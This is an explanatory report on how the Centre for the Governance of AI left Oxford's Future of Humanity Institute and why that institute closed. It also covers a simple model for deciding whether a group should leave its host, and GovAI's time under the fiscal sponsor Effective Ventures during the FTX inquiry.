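# Spinning research groups out of host institutes: the Centre for the Governance of AI and the closure of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

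## What a host institute provides, and how Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed

Many research groups are not legal entities. Such a group has a name, a director and a programme of work, but a larger body, called its host, employs its staff, signs its contracts and holds its money. The host may be a university, an institute or a charity. In a spin-out, an existing group moves its people and programme from its host to a separate organisation. This costs money and takes staff time, and the group may have to give up a well-known name. But a group that stays can disappear if its host closes or stops supporting it, because it has no legal existence of its own.

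The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which studies how governments and companies should manage artificial intelligence, developed as the largest team inside the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford. It spun out in 2021, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. FHI was part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy and had no legal existence of its own. Its staff were University employees, and its grants went into University accounts.

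A group can leave a university and still have a host. Some groups move to a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that holds a project's funds, employs its staff and takes legal responsibility for it. A group is fully independent only when its own legal entity and board hold its money, its contracts and final authority.

### What a host supplies and what it controls

A host employs researchers and provides the sponsorship that foreign staff need for a British work visa. It also receives grants, checks agreements and finds offices. Its reputation helps too, especially when a group is new and its topic is strange. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the institute's final report, Anders Sandberg (2024), who had worked there since 2006, writes that academic funders prefer research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline, all of which FHI lacked when it began.

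Being at Oxford also helped FHI find its first donor. According to the journalist Tom Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom was already a postdoctoral fellow there when he heard that the IT entrepreneur James Martin planned to fund future-focused research at the University. Bostrom made his case to the University's development office.

All of these services give the host a veto. As the employer, Oxford could refuse to hire someone, and this shaped FHI's research. In the early years, outside faculty members sat on the appointment panels, and candidates needed work that the panels could recognise as academic. Sandberg writes that FHI found it nearly impossible to make senior hires in disciplines that belonged to another faculty, and that the rules also shut out people without a conventional academic background. Salaries had to fit Oxford's pay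 structure, even if a donor was willing to pay more.

A university that receives grants on a group's behalf can also decline them. Jan Kulveit, an FHI researcher, led a COVID-19 forecasting project during the first wave of the pandemic and wanted to extend it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world. A philanthropic funder offered the money. According to Ough, the University found it too difficult to accept, partly because the grant would have paid for outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

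Contract renewal is the least visible of these controls, and it proved decisive for FHI. Sandberg says it is basically impossible to dismiss anyone at Oxford, so FHI hired people for two or three years at a time and offered an extension to perhaps 30% of them. This let Bostrom take chances on unusual candidates, but it also meant that the Faculty could end the institute by letting contracts run out, without dismissing anyone.

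### Why people invest in research capacity

A spin-out tries to preserve the capacity that a closure destroys, meaning the people, working relationships, programmes, funding and reputation that together let a group keep doing a kind of work. People concerned with the long-term future treat capacity as something to invest in because they can't say in advance which questions will matter most, and a good team takes years to assemble. FHI's early work, for example, dealt mainly with the ethics of human enhancement. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, meaning the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. FHI hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012 and began a programme on AI governance in 2017. Funding restricted to enhancement ethics would have produced more papers on that subject instead. Sandberg concludes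 that long-term funding with few restrictions on topic is worth more than a large amount of funding, but concedes that organisations can lose their mission and go on consuming resources. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), a later book chapter on the institute, reports a harsher objection from Carla Cremer, a former FHI research scholar, who told Ough that a good part of its research was of low quality and maybe even harmful. If Cremer is right, FHI's capacity was worth less than its admirers suppose, and so was any effort to save it.

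### Growth, freeze and closure

Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with three years of funding from Martin's gift of more than £70 million to the University. FHI received £1.3 million of that gift between 2006 and 2012. It had only three salaried researchers besides the director, and they sometimes took on less relevant projects to pay the bills. Until 2016, about 60% of FHI's funding came from the Oxford Martin School, which Martin's gift had created, and about 20% each came from the reinsurance company Amlin and private donors.

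FHI's funding grew after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014. The European Research Council awarded FHI researchers a €2m grant. Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, then became FHI's most important funder, giving £1.6m in 2017 and £13.3m in 2018. The 2018 grant was about ten times what the Martin School had given in the institute's first six years, and the donation behind it was then the largest in the Faculty's history. Just before the pandemic, FHI had around 40 staff, most of them not philosophers, as well as a changing group of interns and visitors.

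A large part of the £13.3m was never spent. Open Philanthropy had left FHI free to choose its topics, and Sandberg calls the funding unrestricted. But FHI needed posts to spend it on, and every post had to go through the Faculty's administration. Sandberg blames the unspent money on the Faculty's limited capacity to process hires and, later, its hiring freezes. Even when a funder sets generous terms, a hosted group still has to follow its host's rules.

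Sandberg's best-known illustration is a joke unit of work invented by an FHI administrator. One "Oxford" equals reading and writing 308 emails, the effort it took to get one small grant into FHI's account within the Faculty after the funder and the University had both approved it. A single grant doesn't show what was typical, and this one was probably among the worst cases, since the story survived as an office joke. It does suggest that much remained to be settled after the central University approved a grant.

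One participant told Ough that in 2019 FHI staff listed and voted on threats to the institute's existence, and that many wrote down some version of "administrative headwinds", including a possible hiring freeze. The Faculty froze FHI's hiring the next year and also stopped it from raising funds. It relaxed the hiring ban only occasionally, by negotiation.

The Faculty must have had some reason particular to FHI, because the general recruitment freeze that Oxford introduced during the pandemic, in the spring of 2020, doesn't explain the restrictions on FHI. Oxford University's *Recruitment freeze and Redeployment Protocol* applied to posts that the University funded internally, and the student newspaper Cherwell reported an exemption for research posts fully funded by external grants. Most of FHI's funding came from outside the University, and its freeze covered fundraising as well as hiring.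 The University planned its measures for an initial 12 months, according to the BBC's *Coronavirus* report that spring, but FHI's freeze was still in force years later.

A hiring freeze slowly closes a group on short contracts, because people leave at the usual rate and nobody replaces them. Owen Cotton-Barratt, the mathematician who had built FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations roles and sometimes worked 22-hour days, left in June 2022, and the Faculty sent a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. By the time Singh left, FHI's headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level, though GovAI's departure in 2021 presumably accounts for some of the fall. FHI was losing capacity while it had millions of pounds to spend, so a large balance is poor evidence that a group is doing well.

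Two scandals followed. In late 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business collapsed in fraud. He had been planning large donations to work on the long-term future, and the collapse embarrassed everyone associated with that plan, including FHI. Then in January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for a 1996 email in which he had made racist claims about intelligence. The University suspended him during its investigation and forbade him to contact his colleagues. FHI staff asked the University what would happen to the institute, but by Ough's account it would discuss this only with the suspended director. In August 2023 the University told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere.

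During these years, senior staff considered handing management to a chief executive while Bostrom kept charge of research, joining one of Oxford's colleges, transferring to the Faculty of Physics, and leaving the University altogether. None of these plans went ahead. Staff were reluctant to give up the Oxford connection, and they suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging the transfer to Physics, though Ough gives no evidence for this beyond their word. Bostrom later said he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

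In late 2023 the Faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a University IT worker who had come about his computer. FHI closed on 16 April, and its members dispersed, continuing related work elsewhere.

### Two accounts of the closure

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed its closure on "increasing administrative headwinds" within the Faculty, and Sandberg writes of "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". On this account, a fast and flexible institute could not function under rigid rules and slow decisions.

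Sandberg blames FHI as well as the Faculty. "We did not invest enough in university politics and sociality," he writes, adding that FHI several times misjudged how other parts of the University would receive its messages. He also thinks FHI kept the informal habits of a small group for too long as it grew. These admissions deserve more weight than his complaints because they criticize his own institute.

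The University has said very little in public. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after doing so. The spokesperson also recognised FHI's important contribution and expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work. A second statement, printed in Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, called the decision difficult and thanked the research team. Neither statement gives a reason. Ough sent the University detailed questions and received the first statement again, and the chair of the Faculty declined to comment.

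The only specific reason on record for the closure comes from Bostrom, who reports that the University said it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. He also says he asked whether the 1996 email had played a part and was told it had not. Oxford has not contradicted him. Neither the email nor Bankman-Fried's fraud can explain the freeze, which began more than two years before Bostrom's apology, but either scandal could have made the Faculty less willing to rescue an institute that was already shrinking.

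The Faculty has never argued its case, but much of the evidence for it comes from FHI's own people. A philosophy faculty's office had to handle hiring, payroll and grants for dozens of people, most of them from other disciplines, and the University was responsible for them as their employer. FHI staff travelled without risk assessments and used Gmail where the University required Outlook. They once forgot to cancel a SIM card they had bought for a visitor, and the Faculty ended up paying the monthly charges. These were small things, but each made work for another office. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior member of staff, wrote that in his time FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". In his resignation letter, which eventually reached the Faculty, Cotton-Barratt criticised Bostrom for putting his own research ahead of the relationship with the University. FHI also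 asked Open Philanthropy, its largest donor, to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this went down badly, understandably, since the request bypassed the Faculty and came from a donor.

A disagreement about what research was valuable lay behind these problems. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the Faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". A faculty that doubts the value of an institute's research has little reason to put up with the administrative work it creates. The Global Priorities Institute, which opened at Oxford in 2018 to study how to do the most good, belonged to the same Faculty and worked on similarly large questions, but in a more conventional academic style. It outlasted FHI but closed in 2025. Its record is still evidence against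 the idea that the Faculty could not live with any institute of this type.

Nearly all the detail comes from FHI's side. Sandberg warns that his history will "not be unbiased, nor complete", and his account of the final years omits Bostrom's suspension. FHI published the history itself (Future of Humanity Institute, 2024), and the copy in Oxford's archive dates from four days before the closure. Ough is an outsider and reports FHI's faults freely, but most of his sources worked there. *Asterisk*, the magazine that ran his article, discloses that it receives money from Open Philanthropy, and Bostrom hosts the later chapter on his own website. The dates of the freeze, the non-renewal and the closure seem reliable, and the University has not disputed them. Claims about the Faculty's motives are much weaker because they come from people affected by its decisions.

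The two accounts are more alike than their tone suggests. Sandberg attributes the unspent grant partly to the Faculty's limited administrative capacity, and the University reportedly gave the same shortage as its reason for closing FHI. The shortage could justify a pause in hiring, but it is a weaker explanation for a freeze that lasted years, because FHI had money that might have paid for more administrators. Sandberg doesn't explain why it never did, and the University doesn't address the question in its public statements.

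## Deciding whether to leave: why the AI governance group left in 2021

GovAI left Oxford almost three years before FHI closed. The EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*, a reference page on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, dates the departure to June 2021. GovAI explained its decision at the time, and Sandberg gave a different explanation in 2024, when his institute, FHI, was closing.

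### Two accounts of the departure

In its announcement, GovAI said that its director, Allan Dafoe, had the chance to take a senior role at DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The University told the group that Dafoe could not hold a dual appointment, and that GovAI's status as an Oxford research centre depended on his having one. "In response to these constraints," GovAI wrote, "we opted to become an independent nonprofit."

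GovAI also said it had considered a nonprofit before. It expected much lower administrative overhead outside the University and more room to expand its activities. Most of its members already worked at other universities, companies and think tanks.

Sandberg writes that GovAI left "to escape bureaucratic restrictions imposed by the Philosophy Faculty administration", and later in the report he blames "the strictures of university bureaucracy". He doesn't mention the DeepMind offer in either passage.

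These explanations are mostly compatible. The job offer was the trigger and explains why the group left in 2021, but not why it wanted to be a nonprofit. GovAI's stated reasons for that predated the offer. "Lower administrative overhead" is also a milder description of much of what Sandberg calls bureaucratic restrictions.

The accounts differ about what would have happened without the offer. GovAI had considered setting up a nonprofit but had not done so, which suggests that it could have stayed for some time. If Sandberg is right, the group already had enough reason to leave. GovAI's account is better evidence on the timing because it comes from the people who made the decision and dates from when they made it. Sandberg was a colleague at the same institute, writing three years later in what he calls an epitaph. By then the same Faculty had closed FHI, which could lead anyone in his position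 to see the earlier departure as an escape.

The announcement leaves out FHI's hiring freeze, but this is only weak evidence that the freeze didn't matter to the decision. GovAI expected five FHI people to play prominent parts in the new organisation, "pending university approval", and a group that needs a university's consent to share staff is unlikely to criticise that university in public.

Sandberg's report contains a third, more positive explanation, although he doesn't apply it to GovAI directly. He writes that FHI would take up a neglected topic, show that researchers could make progress on it, build a field around it, and let it go once it was established. AI governance fits this pattern well. By 2021 it was FHI's largest team, and when GovAI relaunched as a nonprofit it thanked FHI and the University for "an excellent initial home". On this reading, the group would have left eventually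 even if the Faculty had been easy to work with.

### The refused dual appointment

The University of Oxford's *Council Regulations 5 of 2004* (2004) allow academics to take outside appointments with approval from their head of department, or from the chair of the faculty board in subjects without departments. Academics can spend up to thirty days a year on outside work at full salary. For anything longer, the department or faculty board refers the request to its division, the next tier up in the University, and if the division approves, the University cuts the academic's salary. The regulations also suggest partial or full secondment for very time-consuming posts. The current text includes amendments up to December 2024, but a University application form from October 2020 already required advance approval and referred to the thirty-day rule.

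A senior role at DeepMind would presumably have taken more than thirty days a year. The regulations allowed Oxford to approve such a role, but someone there refused. Under University guidance, heads of department should consider whether the person has the capacity for both jobs, whether the outside interest creates an unmanageable conflict, and whether it could damage the University's reputation. A conflict of interest is easy to see here, since Dafoe would have been running a centre that studies how to govern companies like DeepMind. If that was the reason, the refusal was defensible and had little to do with the Faculty's quarrel with FHI. But Oxford's reason is not on record. GovAI attributes the decision to "the university" without naming an office, so it is also unclear whether the Faculty of Philosophy, which Sandberg blames, was involved.

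Dafoe later became a Visiting Fellow at Oxford while directing frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Allan Dafoe*. A job at DeepMind therefore didn't rule out every Oxford affiliation. This is consistent with the earlier refusal, because a visiting fellow has far less responsibility than the director of a centre.

GovAI's account is harder to reconcile with its choice of Ben Garfinkel as acting director. When the group relaunched, he was still a Research Fellow at FHI and the head of FHI's AI governance team. GovAI didn't explain why he couldn't have led the group from inside the University, given that he could lead it from outside while holding an FHI post. Perhaps Oxford wanted someone more senior in charge of a centre. The group also wanted to keep Dafoe as a co-leader, which Oxford had apparently ruled out, and FHI's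 freeze would have made it hard to recruit a replacement.

The refusal therefore meant the group couldn't carry on exactly as before, but it could probably still have stayed. Dafoe could have turned DeepMind down, or the team could have given up its separate status and continued as part of FHI. I think the word "opted" in GovAI's announcement was accurate, and that the group's older interest in a nonprofit decided its choice.

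### What the group could have known in 2021

The freeze on hiring and fundraising had been in force for months when GovAI left. Ough reports that it came as a shock to FHI in late 2020, and that every former staff member he spoke to believed the Faculty meant it to stifle their work. Several also said that relations had worsened in 2018, when the Faculty got a new chair. Whatever the Faculty's motives, it was clear that a team that could not hire would shrink.

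FHI's closure would have been hard to foresee in 2021. Bankman-Fried's collapse, the row over Bostrom's email and the decision not to renew contracts all came later. FHI had just moved into new offices in May 2021, which suggests that its leaders did not expect it to shut. Staff could reasonably have hoped that the restrictions would ease after the pandemic. Even Bostrom didn't foresee a formal closure. He told Ough he had imagined that the Faculty would "let us bleed out".

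GovAI's stated reasons for leaving were flexibility and growth, and it gave no sign of fearing that FHI would close. Leaving was a survival strategy only in the narrow sense that the group was about to lose its standing as an Oxford centre and wanted to continue under the same leadership. Some people at FHI had worried since 2019 that the institute might not survive, and GovAI's leaders may have privately shared that worry. Without evidence that they did, it is best to treat escaping the closure as a result of the move rather than its purpose.

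### Signs that a group should consider leaving

Complaints about paperwork are a poor guide, because almost every research group in a university has them. The Global Priorities Institute dealt with the same Faculty as FHI and outlasted it. More telling signs are restrictions that fall on one group in particular, or that stop it from replacing people:

- The host blocks hiring or fundraising for a group that has money, and sets no end date. This is the most serious sign, since the group loses capacity every month it waits.
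- The group's official status depends on one person's appointment. GovAI learned this only when Dafoe had another offer. A group can ask its host about it at any time.
- The group has outgrown its host. Ough writes that FHI became larger than the Faculty that housed it. Sandberg, in a passage quoted in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, compares Oxford to a coral reef and FHI to a fish that grew too big for its hole.
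- The host works too slowly for the subject. According to Ough, the Faculty's slowness once cost FHI a recruit. Kulveit, whose pandemic forecasting project lost its chance to expand, came to worry that university grant processing would be too slow for other risks FHI studied as well.
- The group loses control of ordinary things. FHI could no longer update its own website from 2022. That was too late to inform GovAI's decision, but another group could take it as a warning.
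- Attempts at repair have failed, including appeals to people above the immediate host.

Growth can cause some of this trouble. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion passed on gossip that the friction came largely from FHI's attempts to expand through GovAI and its programme for young researchers, which meant hiring many junior people. Another replied that this was misleading or only a small part of the explanation. If GovAI's size had been the main problem, its departure should have eased relations, but the freeze continued for years afterwards.

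### Reasons to stay, and half-measures

Bostrom made the case for staying in a 2018 poem, two years before the freeze. He complains of Oxford's thousand meetings and thousand emails, but writes that its inefficiency leaves "spaces and hiding places for fragile weeds to bloom", and that academic gowns shield odd people from ridicule. This protection helps a small group with a strange topic more than a large group in an established field, which needs less protection and is too large to go unnoticed.

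A university also offers things that money can't easily replace. From 2018 FHI funded doctoral students at Oxford from nearly every academic division, and a small nonprofit would struggle to find such a range of students nearby. Staff may also value their connection to the university, and that attachment was one reason FHI never left.

Leaving the university freed GovAI from the Faculty's delays, but the group then had to do its own administrative work. When it relaunched, it advertised for a chief of staff to take over crucial responsibilities, most of which the director was handling at the time.

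A group can also try alternatives to leaving. Sandberg advises finding "friendly local translators and bridgebuilders" who can explain the group to its host, which is far easier than moving and works best before relations deteriorate. Another option is an outside charity that supports the group while it stays with its host. *Seeking a CEO for new x-risk funding charity in the UK* described plans for one such charity, which would fund research on existential risk and support FHI's work. The chief executive would register it as a charity and as a visa sponsor, so it could presumably have employed foreign researchers itself. Open Philanthropy also recommended $400,000 for FHI's administrative and operational expenses and sent it through the charity Effective Ventures.

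These arrangements can pay for help that a host won't provide, but they can't make the host approve a post or renew a contract. They therefore suit a group whose host is short of staff better than one whose host now opposes it.

### A simple decision model

A rough calculation can help a group weigh the danger of staying against the damage of moving. It needs three estimates:

- h is the chance that the group closes in any given year if it stays with its host.
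- k is the chance that it closes in any given year if it leaves.
- L is the share of its capacity that it loses in the move.

Suppose the yearly risk never changes. A group that stays is certain to be open in the first year, has a chance of 1 − h of being open in the second, (1 − h)² in the third, and so on. Adding these up gives an expected life of 1/h years, counting the year of closure as a full year. By the same reasoning, a group that leaves can expect 1/k years, but at only 1 − L of its former capacity. Leaving therefore preserves more expected capacity when

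(1 − L)/k > 1/h.

These numbers are invented and are not estimates for GovAI or FHI. If h is 0.30, k is 0.15 and L is 0.20, staying gives 1/0.30, or about 3.3 years of full capacity, while leaving gives 0.80/0.15, or about 5.3 years. With the same h and k, leaving is better as long as the group loses less than half its capacity in the move. With h at 0.30 and L at 0.20, leaving is better as long as k is below 0.24.

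Leaving has less of an advantage if the same funder supports the group in both places. Suppose this funder has a 10% chance of withdrawing each year, independent of the other risks, and that its withdrawal would close the group wherever it was. The group then survives a year inside the host with probability 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63, so its yearly risk rises from 0.30 to 0.37. Outside, the risk rises from 0.15 to 0.235. Leaving is still better, but its advantage falls from 2.0 years to 0.7.

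| Invented case | Yearly risk if it stays | Yearly risk if it leaves | Capacity lost in moving | Years of full capacity if it stays | Years of full capacity if it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| More damaging move | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Riskier life outside | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Shared funder, 10% risk | 0.37 | 0.235 | 0.20 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
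| Shared funder, 20% risk | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 2.3 | 2.5 |

Once the yearly risk of losing the funder passes about 31%, staying becomes the better choice. Moving sets the group back immediately, and the benefits that make up for this come over the following years. With an unreliable funder, the group can expect fewer of those years.

Leaving Oxford freed GovAI from the Faculty's control, but it still depended on Open Philanthropy, which was also FHI's main funder. By July 2022, according to the EA Forum, Open Philanthropy had given GovAI almost $3 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund more than $600,000 and Effective Altruism Funds more than $170,000. Open Philanthropy had therefore provided roughly four-fifths of the listed funding.

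However, GovAI had reason to expect a small L. Most of its members already worked outside Oxford, and it expected never to employ most of its collaborators. It also stayed in the same building as FHI. A laboratory with heavy equipment, or a team whose members all held university posts, would have had much more to lose.

The basic formula assumes that a hosted group stays intact until it closes, which overstates the value of staying with a host that has frozen hiring. If the group loses a fifth of its remaining capacity every year, its expected total falls from 1/h to 1/(1 − 0.8(1 − h)). Staying is then worth 2.3 years instead of 3.3 if h is 0.30, and 4.2 years instead of 20 if h is only 0.05. Even the second figure is less than the 5.3 years from leaving. A group under a long freeze can thus have good reason to leave even if it thinks closure is unlikely, and in 2021 GovAI could observe the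 freeze but not the chance of closure.

In the starting case, waiting a year before moving also lowers the group's expected years from 5.3 to about 4.7 (1 + 0.70 × 5.3). If the delay also raises the loss in moving from 20% to 40%, because people have left, the figure drops to 3.8. Waiting makes sense mainly when the group expects to learn something soon, such as whether a new head of department will lift a freeze.

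The hardest number to estimate is h, and hindsight distorts the estimate. FHI's closure doesn't prove that the risk was high in 2021, because an institute with a yearly risk of only 10% has a 27% chance of closing within three years. But with k at 0.15 and L at 0.20, a group only has to judge whether its yearly risk inside the host is above or below about 19%, which doesn't require a precise figure.

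The model's assumptions are crude. It holds risks constant, although a new organisation is probably most fragile in its first few years, when it has little money in reserve. It also treats the loss from moving as permanent, which makes leaving look worse than it is, because a group that can hire again may recover and outgrow its old size. The assumption that nothing survives a closure overstates the case for leaving a risky host, because a closed group may revive under another host, or its members may continue the work separately, as FHI's did.

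## Choosing a new legal home: from Oxford to Effective Ventures to full independence

From the day a group leaves its host, someone else has to employ its staff and hold its money. The group can move to another department or university, join a fiscal sponsor, or set up its own organisation. GovAI joined a sponsor in 2021 and moved into its own organisation three years later.

### The options compared

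| | Another department or university | Fiscal sponsor | Own charity or nonprofit company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the staff | The new university | The sponsor | The group's own organisation |
| Who holds the money | The new university | The sponsor, usually in funds restricted to the project | The group's own organisation |
| Who can close the group | The department, faculty or university | The sponsor's trustees | Its own board |
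| How soon it can start | Hard to predict, because the new host must approve the move and create the posts | Within months (about four for GovAI) | More slowly (about a year for GovAI, which had a sponsor in the meantime) |
| Main costs | Overheads on grants, university pay scales and hiring rules | The sponsor's charges, exposure to its other projects, and a second move later | Finance, legal and personnel staff, audits, insurance and the leaders' time |

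A funder who supplies most of the money can also close the group under any of these arrangements, simply by stopping.

A group that moves to another university keeps its academic titles and access to students, but it is still not a legal entity. The new host must want the group, and it gets every power the old one had. FHI's leaders considered a much smaller move, to Oxford's Faculty of Physics, but it never happened. GovAI's 2021 announcement, *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, doesn't mention trying another university. A move like that would have suited the group badly, because most of its members worked elsewhere and it wanted to keep a leader whom DeepMind employed. A new host might have objected to the leader's DeepMind job, as Oxford did.

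A group that sets up its own organisation gets the most control but also takes on the most work. Before it can pay anyone, it has to register a company, recruit a board, open a bank account, set up payroll and apply for tax-exempt status. In its 2021 announcement, GovAI said it was still setting up the organisation, forming a board and raising money. A group whose university contracts are about to end can't always wait until these steps are finished.

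A fiscal sponsor already has a bank account, payroll and charitable status, so the group can start work much sooner, but it must answer to trustees who also oversee other projects. If it later wants independence, it will also have to move twice. If each move hypothetically reduced the group's capacity by 10%, two moves would reduce it by 19%, so using a sponsor would make sense only if the time saved made up for the capacity lost in the second move.

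The time GovAI saved by starting under a sponsor, Effective Ventures, was probably worth it. GovAI relaunched in October 2021, about four months after leaving Oxford. Its later move to its own organisation took about a year from Effective Ventures' decision to release its projects, and by then GovAI had an experienced staff, funding and an advisory board ready to take over.

### How fiscal sponsorship works

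Sponsors differ in their terms, but in the full form of sponsorship, where the project becomes part of the sponsor, the arrangement usually runs like this:

1. The sponsor's trustees check that the project falls within their charity's purposes, because a charity can't spend money outside them. This was an easy test at Effective Ventures (EV), GovAI's sponsor, whose UK charity may pursue any charitable purpose its trustees choose.
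2. The two sides agree in writing what the sponsor will do, what it will charge and how the project can leave.
3. The project's staff sign employment contracts with the sponsor. The sponsor also signs the project's leases and supplier contracts.
4. Donors give to the sponsor and name the project. The sponsor records these gifts as restricted funds, which a charity may spend only on the purpose the donor had in mind.
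5. The trustees delegate everyday decisions to the project's director. They remain legally responsible for the project and can overrule the director.
6. The sponsor pays the bills, runs the payroll and publishes one set of accounts covering all its projects.
7. The project eventually closes, moves to another sponsor, or transfers its staff, money and contracts to an organisation of its own.

In a lighter form of sponsorship, the project already has a legal entity, and the sponsor only collects donations and passes them on as grants. The project employs its own people and can more easily survive the sponsor's closure, but it has to do most of its own administration.

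Many sponsors charge a percentage of a project's income. What GovAI paid EV isn't public, but both organisations' accounts suggest the scale. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* puts the charity's central support costs at £6.2m, about 26% of its spending that year excluding grants to others. The figure includes £1.7m in professional fees, some of which presumably went on the legal troubles described below, so a sponsor without such troubles should cost less. EV UK had an average of 16 support staff for 93 people working on projects. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) lists overheads of $1.1m out of $3.9m in spending, or 28%, but doesn't separate payments to EV from expenses like rent.

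Restricted funds give a project some protection, but its leaders can easily overestimate how much. At the end of June 2024 about £27.8m of EV UK's £43.3m was restricted, so its trustees could not simply move that money to a project they preferred. But a project with restricted funds is still not a separate legal person, so anyone with a claim against it brings the claim against the charity that employs everybody. Before signing, a group should ask a lawyer how much of another project's restricted money could be used to meet such a claim.

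### GovAI's temporary sponsor

GovAI's sponsor in October 2021 was a charity then called the Centre for Effective Altruism. The charity later renamed itself Effective Ventures (EV), though one of its projects kept the old name. EV had a UK charity and a closely linked US one, and it sponsored many other projects, including the careers service 80,000 Hours. GovAI announced that it had relaunched as a nonprofit. This was true in that it now belonged to a charity instead of a university, but it still wasn't a separate legal entity.

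On a governance page published while Effective Ventures (EV) sponsored it, GovAI called the relationship temporary, a way to operate while it became a registered charitable organisation. GovAI ran separately from EV's other projects, and its director, Ben Garfinkel, made the final decisions within the group, but EV's trustees had authority over it. GovAI also had an advisory board, which was to become its governing board when it became independent. GovAI said it was committed to following this board's recommendations, "although they are not yet binding".

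A promise to follow the advisory board's advice would have given GovAI little protection if EV's trustees had wanted to cut its budget or close it, because the board couldn't have stopped them. GovAI did have an ally in Tasha McCauley, who sat on its advisory board and was also a trustee of EV UK until March 2024. But a charity trustee has to act in the interests of the whole charity, so her seat could not guarantee that GovAI would get its way.

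The new arrangement solved the problem that had triggered the departure from Oxford. Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder, took his job at DeepMind and also chaired the advisory board, a smaller role than the co-leadership GovAI had first announced. GovAI acknowledged on its governance page that his two positions could conflict, and required anyone with a moderate or strong conflict of interest to stay out of the decision.

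EV's trustees formally had much the same power over GovAI as Oxford had held, but they seem to have used it very differently. There is no sign that EV ever froze GovAI's hiring or stopped it from raising money.

### FTX's collapse and the charity inquiry

Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, about thirteen months after GovAI's relaunch. The collapse put GovAI at risk through its ties to EV. FTX and its affiliates had given money to EV, one EV UK trustee was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and another was an unpaid adviser to the foundation's Future Fund.

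On 19 November, EV UK reported the bankruptcy to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. It told the regulator that it held £3.3m and $300,000 of FTX money. By early December, the trustees had excluded their two colleagues with conflicts of interest from decisions about the bankruptcy.

The Commission opened a statutory inquiry on 19 December 2022, according to its report, its press release and Civil Society's *Commission probes charity backed by failed crypto platform* (2023). Some accounts date the inquiry to 2023 because the public only heard of it in January. In a statement that month, Effective Ventures (2023) said the UK charity didn't depend on FTX-related funds for its future operations.

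The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024), published on 22 May after a seventeen-month inquiry, concluded that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" after the collapse. They had ring-fenced the FTX money and asked the National Crime Agency for legal protection before doing anything with it. The Commission found no evidence that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests.

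It was less happy with how the charity had run itself before the crisis:

- EV UK had no dedicated finance team until 2022, and it neither followed its financial policies properly nor reviewed them regularly as its income grew.
- New trustees did not have to disclose possible conflicts of interest until October 2022, a month before FTX failed.
- Nobody gave trustees or staff formal training in how to recognise or handle such conflicts.
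- It was not always clear whether the two trustees with FTX ties were acting for EV or for the FTX Foundation.

In its press release, the Charity Commission (2024) added that EV had since strengthened its financial controls and conflict policies. Both trustees had resigned. The inquiry also examined how EV had handled an earlier safeguarding incident involving a former trustee, and found no wider pattern within the charity.

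These findings are the best evidence about EV's conduct, because the regulator could compel people to hand over documents. EV also commissioned and paid for an investigation by the law firm Mintz, which conducted dozens of interviews and found no evidence that anyone at EV had known of the fraud. EV has not published that investigation. Neither inquiry covers everything a sponsored project would want to know. The Commission has power only over the UK charity, and most of the FTX money had gone to the American one.

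According to *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV*, a December 2023 post on the EA Forum, EV's two charities paid the bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The UK charity paid $4,246,503 (£3,340,021), a manageable sum at less than 6% of its spending in the year to June 2023, which leaves about $22.5m for the US charity. EV said that the money came either from FTX's own gifts or from donors who had agreed to this use, and that other donors' gifts would not go towards the settlement.

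GovAI's governance page doesn't list FTX among its main funders, but GovAI was part of the charity under investigation, and its staff worked for trustees who had to deal with a regulator and a bankruptcy estate. A project can be exposed to problems with its sponsor's donors even if it chooses its own carefully.

### Why EV released its projects

In November 2023 EV UK's trustees decided to turn every project they sponsored into an independent organisation, which they expected to take one to two years. They would sponsor no new projects and expected the charity to wind down afterwards.

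EV explained in the December post that its structure had helped projects start with less friction, but that the events of the previous year had "made the costs of centralization and EV's structure much more salient". Many of the projects were by now well established. EV expected independence to make the network of effective altruism organisations more resilient and to let each project choose a structure suited to its needs. It also expected some friction.

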